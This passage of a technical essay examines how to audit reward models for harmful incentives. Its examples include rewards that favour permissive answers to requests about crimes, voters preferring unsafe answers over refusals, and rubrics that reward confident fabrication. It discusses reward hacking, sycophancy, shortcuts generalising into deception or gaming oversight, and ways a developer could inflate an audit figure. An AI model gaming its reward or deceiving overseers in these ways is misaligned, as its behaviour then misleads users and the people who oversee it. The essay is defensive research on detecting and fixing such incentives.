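| 1 | Permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 | Specific practical advice (0.35), length (0.27) |
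| 2 | Giving explicit personal or sensitive details | 0.11 | Informativeness and detail (0.71) |
| 3 | Biased and prejudiced language | 0.10 | Informativeness and detail (0.33), less endorsement of illegal activities (0.03) |
| 4 | None | – | Specificity and detail (0.78), repetitive refusals or disclaimers (0.03), ethical filtering (0.00) |

An auditor who ran the search once would have learned about one of these problems or none. The runs also differ in direction, with Run 1 giving a positive weight to permissiveness about illegal acts and Run 3 giving a small positive weight to endorsing them less. These results could both be true, since a response can discuss a crime in detail without recommending it. But the weights come from only 100 prompts, scored by a judge whose scores agree only moderately with people's, so the sign of a weight of 0.03 deserves little trust. A weight of 0.08 is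 a reason to read the responses, and reading them provided good evidence for this finding.

Chen and colleagues do not plot Model-Fit for this reward model, so readers cannot check whether the 14 runs that missed the problem fitted the reward as well as the 20 that found it. Because the weights are small, the fit probably would not distinguish the two groups.

Chen and colleagues also tested a repair. One run had found the objective "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions", so they replaced it with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice" and retrained the policy on the edited list. Ten new searches on the resulting policy found no misaligned incentive. If each search had a 58.8% chance of finding one, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 7,000. If the chance of finding this particular harm were only 20%, ten misses would happen 11%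 of the time. The retraining also used the edited list in place of the original reward model, which removed anything harmful in the original residual. The experiment therefore supports replacing a reward with its corrected explanation, but is weaker evidence that a developer can patch the reward model itself.

### Left in the residual

Early in a search, harmful incentives may sit in the prompts with the largest residuals. Obj-Disco and its random-sampling variant differ only in which prompts the proposer reads. Reading those with the largest residuals, instead of a random sample, raised the number of runs with a flagged objective from 11 to 20. The difference is borderline (p = 0.051), but it would be expected if general objectives such as detail explain most prompts well and leave large errors where the reward favours something harmful. A search that stops after two or three objectives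 can miss such an incentive.

Rules that apply only occasionally are especially easy to lose, and ARGO's rubrics for Population B lost most of theirs. In the first 200 steps of the search that Sodhi and colleagues ran, the rubrics contained rules called "gates" that overrode the ordinary scoring. If a response gave procedural instructions that facilitate harm, the safety gate capped its overall score at 3, however good the rest was. Other gates dealt with invented citations and false claims to have looked something up.

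From step 200 to step 599, the typical rubric assigned 30% of the weight to fulfilling the task and 5% to safety and ethics. Under a plain weighted sum, a response with no marks for safety and full marks for everything else would score 95 out of 100. The rubric also included an instruction for the judge to change the weights for sensitive topics, which reduces the problem. After step 600, the rubrics still had a safety category, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, but usually no fixed weight for it.

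Sodhi and colleagues attribute the accompanying rise in agreement to the gates being brittle and easy to misapply, which is plausible. Another possible explanation, inferred from the method rather than reported by them, is that a rule that rarely applies has little effect on average agreement, so the search may drop it. Suppose a safety gate matters in 0.5% of pairs, and the judge would otherwise guess on those. A perfect gate adds 0.25 percentage points of agreement. Now suppose the judge also misapplies the gate to 1% of the remaining pairs, where its accuracy falls from 76% to 50%. That lowers agreement by 0.26 points. Agreement would then be slightly higher without the gate, even though the gate is right in every case where it is needed. ARGO minimises a divergence averaged over pairs rather than maximising agreement directly, but that objective has the same weakness.

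If the gate is dropped from the rubric, it remains in the reward model, and the explanation becomes less accurate on exactly those pairs, much as the additive explanation in the trigger example failed on every triggered prompt. But the judge may apply a sensible safety standard without written instructions, in which case little changes in practice.

A missing safeguard is even harder to find, because it leaves no residual. Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco on three public reward models, using the same dialogues and policy model. For the larger of two Skywork models, the objectives it found included avoiding harmful or sensitive queries (0.37) and refusing unethical requests (0.12). The smaller Skywork model favoured cautious ambiguity on controversial topics (0.37) and safety disclaimers (0.29). The third model, DeBERTaV3, favoured less explicit and inappropriate content (0.48) but had no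 objective for refusing. Even if an explanation of DeBERTaV3 had an R² of 100%, someone would notice the missing incentive to refuse only by comparing its list of objectives with another model's or with a list of what ought to be there.

### Behind a harmless name

One of the random-sampling runs in the safety case study listed "increase factual specificity about poisons" with a weight of 0.23, almost three times the weight of permissiveness in the representative run. But the paper counts this run among those that found no misalignment. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to be conservative and to treat greater specificity or detail as generally helpful. The phrase could describe a model that tells parents which cleaning products are toxic or one that helps a poisoner choose a dose, and the only way to tell which is to read the responses.

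Objectives for detail can absorb a harmful incentive in the same way. When a user asks for help with a crime, a refusal is usually short and contains no practical advice, so detail and permissiveness tend to rise together. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, length is unrelated to either, and the weights are those from the representative run. Leaving out permissiveness then raises the weight of specific advice from 0.35 to 0.41 and reduces the explained variance by less than 1%. Most of the harmful incentive is still counted as explained, but it is attributed to specific advice, an objective that sounds harmless.

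The rubric for ARGO's Population A has several categories of this kind. "Concrete Deliverables & Examples" ranks above accuracy. "Helpfulness & Proactivity" includes offering guesses, and "Tone, Affinity & Adaptiveness" includes affirming the user's sentiment in warm or confident language. According to the accompanying notes, the reward model may also penalise over-caution, or a refusal to guess when the user invites speculation. Each heading sounds like good service, but together the categories describe a reward for confident agreement. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this reward could increase fabricated claims that become apparent only on closer review.

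Some names instead make a preference look worse than it probably is. The preference against emphasising sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset was probably a dislike of digression rather than hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues note that 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and that in the examples they examined, sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, and would then do so even for users who ask about it. The same team found that uncertainty and deflection lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points among HH-RLHF annotators. The intended lesson may be to give a helpful answer where possible, but a model could learn to sound certain.

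Developers can try to avoid the naming problem by building the objectives into the reward model. ArmoRM produces 19 labelled scores, including one for safety, and a gating network combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf points out that such a model has no single reward direction, so for overall analyses his software uses the average of the 19 instead. An auditor who reports one average weight for safety could miss a type of prompt for which the gating network gives safety almost no weight.

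A test on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of paired answers, shows how far the overall score and the safety score can diverge. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs and checked how often each scorer preferred the answer that the dataset marks as chosen:

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's choice |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM, overall score | 74.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, overall score | 73.0% |
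| ArmoRM, safety score alone | 45.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the safety score leaned slightly against the dataset's choices (p = 0.033). The study's interpretation is that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The result doesn't establish that the chosen answers were dangerous, because the lean is small (about 24 pairs out of 500) and safety was probably not at stake in many of the random pairs. Nor does it establish that ArmoRM's safety score measures safety. It does show that a scorer can reproduce about three quarters of a dataset's choices while its "safety" component disagrees with those choices more often than it agrees. Someone who saw only the 74.6% and the list of 19 labels would have no reason to suspect this.

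### Large, explained and harmful

The most harmful incentive in any of these audits was both large and visible. In the votes from LMArena, three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe. The largest effect was a 31-point preference against refusals, a feature that appeared in 16% of pairs. When Movva and colleagues checked the pairs with the strongest values for this feature, they found that one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one.

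Voters also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions, by 14 points. This could have reflected a dislike of refusals, but the effect did not change when the team controlled for the refusal feature or, separately, removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused.

LMArena was also the dataset on which the features came closest to a trained reward model. It therefore had both a high explained share and a serious safety problem, and the good explanation made the problem visible. But individual votes are noisy, and even this preference accounts for little of their variance. The 31 points are the difference between pairs in which the first response refuses and pairs in which the second does, so a refusal moves the chance of winning about 15.5 points from even. With a prevalence of 16%, that is roughly 0.16 × 0.155² ÷ 0.25, or 1.5% of the variance in votes.

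The consequences were much larger than one would expect from 1.5%. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing the labels of 1,000 pairs raised this to 46.2%. The paper reports a 37% improvement, meaning 37 percentage points, and accuracy more than quintupled.

The same votes rank chatbots on a public leaderboard. Reversing the labels changed the Elo ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A developer who used the original ranking to choose between two versions of a model would have been selecting for fewer refusals.

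### Whether small incentives stay small

A developer might accept all this but argue that a small incentive usually has a small effect, so if specific advice earns four times as much reward as permissiveness, training will mostly produce specific advice. This argument has some merit. Under best-of-16, with normal and independent scores and a reward made up of only the three objectives above, permissiveness would account for just 3% of the gain in reward.

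However, the change in behaviour is proportional to the square root of the share of reward variance. The average score for specific advice would rise by 1.4 of its standard deviations, and the average for permissiveness by 0.31. The rise in permissiveness is modest, but it would double the proportion of responses more than two standard deviations above the old average, from 2.3% to about 4.6%.

Stronger optimisation weakens the reply further, because a behaviour with a large bonus has little room to become more common once most responses show it. In a simple example, specific advice and permissiveness are all-or-nothing behaviours that occur independently, with bonuses of 0.35 and 0.08. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of each behaviour by $e^{c/\beta}$, where $c$ is its bonus. Half of the reference policy's responses in this example give specific advice,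 and 1% are permissive.

| β | Responses with specific advice | Permissive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 36% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 97% |

The developer's reply holds up well down to a β of 0.05, because almost all the visible change is in specific advice. Below that, nearly every response already contains specific advice, so the policy can gain more reward only from other features. The bonus for permissiveness is the same in every row, and whether its effect stays small depends on its size relative to β.

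GRPO can have a similar effect because it divides reward differences by the standard deviation within each group of responses. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and four of the eight sampled responses comply while four refuse. If the reward model scores them the same in every other respect, the compliant responses receive 0.08 more reward, and the standard deviation is 0.04. After scaling, the compliant responses get a training signal of +1 and the refusals −1. A gap of 0.35 would produce the same signals. When the eight responses also differ widely in other respects, the standard deviation is larger and the 0.08 gap has little effect on the signal. As training makes responses more alike in the qualities with large weights, those with small weights gain influence.

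*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes a broader argument that optimisation can amplify small flaws, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward model compresses many human concerns into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce, and a flaw that looks minor in a controlled test can become a serious failure in a more capable model. The survey also argues that harmless-looking shortcuts can generalise into deception or attempts to game oversight. The hypothesis is a framework for organising other people's findings, and it does not predict how large an incentive must be to produce these effects.

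Other factors reduce the risk. A strong KL penalty or a short training run keeps the policy in the upper rows of the table. A second reward can also oppose the harmful one, as OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently restrained sycophancy in GPT-4o until the April 2025 update weakened that signal. Training also cannot reinforce a behaviour that the policy never produces.

In the safety case study, the final policy showed harmful behaviour even though the harmful objectives had weights of only about 0.1. But the larger incentive for detail may have contributed, since a detailed answer to a harmful request is also a permissive one. Separating the two effects would require training the same policy several times, changing only the size of a bonus for one harmful behaviour, and counting how often that behaviour appears each time.

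## What an audit should report beside the headline figure

Six further tests cover most of what R² does not establish. They range from one that reuses data a training run already produces to several that need extra training runs. An auditor can report the results of all six in a few sentences.

### Measuring again as the policy changes

An R² computed before training describes responses that the policy may soon stop giving. Recomputing it on the policy's own outputs at regular intervals addresses this. GRPO makes this fairly easy, because it already draws and scores several responses to each prompt. The auditor only has to add a judge's scores on each objective, subtract each prompt's mean and compute the within-prompt R². With 500 prompts, eight responses to each and five objectives, this takes 20,000 calls to the judge at every checkpoint.

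An audit should report two other numbers beside R². The first is the average residual, computed with the weights and starting value from before training. The increase in this average since then is the part of the reward gain that the named objectives don't explain. The second is the typical error in reward points, which is useful because training tends to make responses more alike, and this lowers R² even if the explanation is as accurate as before.

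A good result certifies that the explanation still predicts which of the policy's current responses will score best. It also lets the auditor apply the chi-squared limit again, starting from the current policy. If the within-prompt R² is 70% and the next stretch of training has a χ² of 0.1, the average residual can move by at most 0.17 standard deviations. Ten such stretches could still add up to 1.7 standard deviations, so the auditor has to keep measuring.

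Obj-Disco comes close to this test by fitting weights to early checkpoints and checking them on the last one. In the GRPO runs with open-source reward models, the checkpoints came from steps 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that used only the first and last checkpoints. Its Model-Fit was often lower, and it found a harmful incentive in one of four runs on the helpfulness reward model, compared with three of four for the full method. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

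An audit should also check agreement among the highest-scoring responses separately. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from behaviour alone, by training a network to pick out the trained policy's response from among several by the untrained one. In tests on five known reward models, the correlation between reconstructed and actual reward was 0.86 to 0.91 (an R² of 74% to 83%), and the two rewards' top tenths of responses overlapped by 89% to 93%. If the rewards had been jointly normal with a correlation of 0.89, the overlap would have been about two thirds. Agreement at the top can evidently be much better than one would expect from the correlation, though it was much worse in the example of the rare high-scoring response.

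### Reading the largest misses

A safety audit should also report the individual responses that earn far more reward than the explanation predicts, because people need to read them. Obj-Disco already looks for prompts with large residuals, but it averages the residuals over each prompt's whole trajectory because Chen and colleagues wanted to find systematic trends, not isolated outliers.

The reward model takes little compute to run, so the auditor can use it to filter responses for the judge. The auditor draws 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts, scores them all with the reward model, and sends only the top ten for each prompt to the judge. With five objectives, this takes 100,000 reward scores but only 5,000 calls to the judge. If one response in 10,000 is of the rare kind that scores 5 in the earlier example, this search will find about ten of them, almost all ranked first for their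 prompt. A random sample of 5,000 responses would probably contain none.

A stronger search trains a copy of the policy to maximise the residual, and can reach responses that ordinary sampling would never produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that when testers optimise for failures, the search can find some that are too rare ever to come up in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

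Auditors can also write the difficult cases themselves. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a version with one deliberate fault. For the legal and compliance questions, a language model made the faulty versions by rewriting sound answers at almost the same length, and law students checked the results under attorneys' supervision. Eight open reward models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. One model that averaged 74% did so in only 21% of the pairs in which the faulty version had lost its appropriate caveats, so it rewarded unwarranted confidence in a way its average did not show.

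It is hard to identify an objective from examples. Chen and colleagues showed 20 participants four sets of responses, each set tracing one prompt through training, and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. Participants chose correctly 39.9% of the time when the method had selected the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Reviewers therefore need many examples of each suspected pattern, and preferably knowledge of the subject.

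Reading the 200 largest misses takes one person ten hours at three minutes per response. If reviewers find nothing harmful, the audit has ruled out large harmful bonuses that the search could reach. Small ones can remain, because a bonus of 0.08 for permissiveness, for example, would rarely put a response near the top of the list.

### Limits on what the sample could have missed

Suppose an auditor checks n responses and finds no case of some harmful behaviour. If its true frequency is p, the chance of drawing no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the frequency at which that chance falls to 5%:

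$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Responses checked, with no case found | 95% upper limit | Cases per million responses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Ruling out a 1-in-10,000 behaviour takes about 30,000 responses. Obj-Disco computes its final weights from 100 randomly drawn prompts. A type of prompt that makes up one in a thousand prompts would be missing from nine in ten such samples.

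The rule assumes that the judge detects every case. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The responses must also be independent. Drawing 300 responses to each of 100 prompts gives 30,000 responses, but these support the limit of 1 in 10,000 only for those 100 prompts. If the auditor never drew a certain type of prompt, the limit on that type's share of all prompts is still 3/100, or 3%. The limit also applies only to the policy that produced the responses, since later training can make a rare behaviour much more common.

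Testing each prompt once can be very misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to get around their safety training. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge labelled the responses. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for 63% of requests, so people need to check the hits.

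Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare harmful response with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the unsafe version, so a response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as one thousandth of a case. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a harm that someone has already named. Harmless rewording of a request could also change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about others.

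Jones and colleagues go further and forecast failures that did not appear in the test. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question, and convert it to the score −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

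For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The line through these two points shrinks the exponent by a quarter for every tenfold increase in queries:

$$10^{-4},\quad 10^{-3},\quad 10^{-2.25},\quad 10^{-1.69}$$

The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time.

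The method assumes that deployment brings more queries of the same kinds as those in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tried. Forecasts are useful for behaviours that become gradually more likely across ordinary queries, but they cannot replace a search for triggers that the sample may not contain.

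### Training on each reward and counting the harm

Computing Model-Fit already requires one policy trained on the explanation and one trained on the full reward. Counting harmful responses from both, and from the reference policy, is more informative about safety. The rates in this table are invented:

| Reference policy | Trained on explanation | Trained on full reward | Likely source of the difference |
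|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% | Something in the residual encourages harm |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | The named objectives encourage harm |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.6% | The residual contains a safeguard |

Model-Fit could be 95% in all three rows. In the last row, an auditor who saw only the policy trained on the explanation would conclude that the full reward causes harm that it actually prevents.

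Beigi and colleagues point out that a reconstructed reward can match the original on average and still differ in the regions that most influence training. They therefore ran a version of this comparison, training new policies on their reconstructed rewards with the same settings as the original policies. In one case, the mean true reward was 2.15 before training, 4.55 after training on the original reward and 4.41 after training on the reconstruction, which therefore reproduced 94% of the gain. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's response to the original policy's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, depending on the reward model, where 50% would mean no preference. They also tested general knowledge and mathematics but did not count harmful responses.

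That count needs large samples. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% probability takes about 2,300 responses from each policy, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Training runs also differ by chance, so each reward needs several runs. Training on the explained reward is slow because a judge must score every response on every objective. A developer could save money by using a smaller policy, but it might miss exploits that a more capable one would find.

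If training on the full reward produces no more harm than training on the explanation alone, the auditor has evidence that the residual is harmless for these prompts and this amount of training. Much longer training needs a new comparison.

### Editing the reward and training again

The previous test can place the harm in the residual or in the named objectives, but it cannot show which objective is responsible. To find out, the auditor has to change one part of the reward, retrain, and count how often the behaviour occurs before and after the change. Nadaf found that a component's contribution to the reward did not predict its causal effect, which is a good reason to insist on this step. Three research teams have tried repairs and checked them to different extents.

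Chen and colleagues used the same search method to find the harmful objective they replaced and to confirm, in ten clean runs, that it was gone. Any blind spot in that method would affect both results. They did not report how often the policy gave harmful advice before and after the repair, which would have been more direct evidence.

HARVE changes the weights in the reward model's final step, without any training. For each type of fault, the method collects pairs in which the reward model prefers the faulty response, and averages the differences between the internal states of the two responses. This gives a direction associated with the fault. If $w$ is the list of final weights and $P$ projects onto the directions for several faults, the edited weights are

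$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

With α = 1, the reward no longer depends on those directions. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values of α from 1.10 to 2.50, so their edited models penalise those directions.

On the types of fault it targeted, the method raised the rate at which reward models preferred the sound response by an average of 21.1 percentage points, and did 13.7 points better than the stronger of two fine-tuning methods. (Averaging the results for the eight individual models gives 24.0 and 16.6 points instead.) But on the other types of fault, three of the eight models got worse, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, and one model's score on a separate set of mathematics questions fell from 36% to 29%. The team did not train a policy on any edited reward, so it is unknown whether better choices between existing pairs of responses lead to better behaviour.

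In IR3, Beigi and colleagues break their reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, then flag features that contribute unusually much to the reward of known bad examples. In the version that works best on most measures, they subtract the flagged contributions from the reward and train the policy further.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the proxy reward and the reward that stands for true quality | 1.86 | 0.41 |
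| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 91.2% |

This is the strongest of the three results because it is based on the policy's behaviour and includes a check that the repair did not simply make the policy refuse less. The method still needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each fault, so it can repair only problems that someone has already recognised. Like the repair by Chen and colleagues, it replaces the original reward instead of editing it.

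If a repair lowers the targeted behaviour, as measured by a different detector, that is good evidence that the edited part caused the behaviour. Each edit requires at least one training run, and separating overlapping causes, such as detail and permissiveness, requires a run for each combination.

### Repeating the audit

Automated audits involve a good deal of chance, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of Obj-Disco. An auditor should therefore repeat the whole search and report how many runs found each objective. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a harmful incentive, it takes 14 independent runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

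How often findings recur across runs also gives a rough idea of how much the audit has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be new is the share of findings so far that have turned up only once. The four published runs on the helpfulness reward model found three concerning objectives, each in a single run. Three findings are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that further runs would find more.

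The best evidence on repeatability comes from the neighbouring field of automated interpretability, where one language model describes a feature of a sparse autoencoder and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated this process while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. They used four scoring methods on features from two language models.

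The intraclass correlation measures reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When only the random draw changed, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.35, and values below 0.5 count as poor. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten or twenty best features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Rewording the descriptions mattered far less for most methods. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, although researchers often use such scores to compare designs.

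The intraclass correlation has the same weakness as R², since it falls when the features under test are all about equally easy to describe. A low correlation is still a problem in that case, because scores that barely differ are a poor basis for ranking features. For one language model, the average on one scoring method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while the intraclass correlation was only 0.15. A reward audit could similarly produce an R² near 90% in every run but a different list of objectives each time.

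Repeated runs are most informative when they differ in more than their random draw. If every run uses the same proposer and judge, a finding that recurs in all of them may reflect a bias of those two models. The finding is much more likely to be a property of the reward if it still appears after both are replaced.

### What OpenAI measures before release

Some laboratory practice already resembles the third test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) announced an addition to the company's pre-release safety review. The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), explains the procedure. Staff take recent user conversations with identifying details removed, keep the beginning of each, and let the new model write the next response. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and estimate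 how often each kind will occur. After release, they measure the real rates in the same way to check their predictions.

*OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that a simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Using realistic prompts addresses a serious weakness of small audit samples, and most evaluations don't include a comparison with real rates.

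The 3/n rule still limits the method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses resolution when events are rare enough, and proposes a way to search for extreme behaviour and estimate its probability under ordinary prompts. OpenAI also acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real user conversations, because these are private. An outside auditor with access to the reward model and the policy could run most of the six tests, but would have to rely on the developer for representative prompts.

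Deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves, while a reward audit is meant to identify the incentives training gave it. If simulation shows that a new model flatters users more than the last one did, an audit can help locate the reward responsible.

### One figure or several

A single headline figure is useful because it lets readers compare explanations on a fixed set of responses. Calculating it takes almost no extra work once the judge has scored the responses. Readers will also question a fall from 90% to 60% on the first page of a report, but they may miss one bad result among many in an appendix.

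A developer whose reputation depends on R² has an incentive to raise it, even in ways that don't make the policy safer. The developer can pool responses from weak and strong models, count the variance between prompts, add objectives, or choose a judge that shares the reward model's tendencies. The developer could also simplify the reward so that a judge can predict it more easily, which might remove either an obscure harmful incentive or a safety rule that applies to one response in 200.

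Training on an evaluation figure is not always harmful. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately fine-tuned models to make the forecasts of Jones and colleagues more accurate. In their two main experiments, the squared forecast error fell by factors of 14 to 60, and worst-case risk fell about as much as it did under training that targeted risk directly, or more. But training can also make a forecast more accurate by making the model riskier until it matches the prediction. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum blocked the part of each update that would raise a risk score.

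R² needs similar protection. Someone other than the developer should choose the responses, and should do so after the explanation is final. The figure should also appear in the same paragraph as the results of the other tests, so that nobody can quote it from a page that leaves them out. Such a paragraph might read as follows, with invented numbers throughout:

All numbers in this example audit statement are invented. Five objectives explain 90% of reward variance across 4,000 new responses, and 72% of the variance among responses to the same prompt. The second figure is 58% on the final policy's responses. Reviewers read the 200 responses with the largest residuals, and 31 involved false certainty. The judge found no weapons instructions in 30,000 responses to independently drawn prompts, which gives a 95% upper limit on their rate of 1 in 10,000 if the judge missed none. False certainty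 occurred in 2% of responses before training, 3% after training on the five objectives alone and 7% after training on the full reward. Penalising it and retraining reduced the rate to 2%, according to a second detector. Seven of twelve repeated audits found the same incentive for false certainty. The audit covered only single answers in English, and excluded tasks in which the model acts over many steps.
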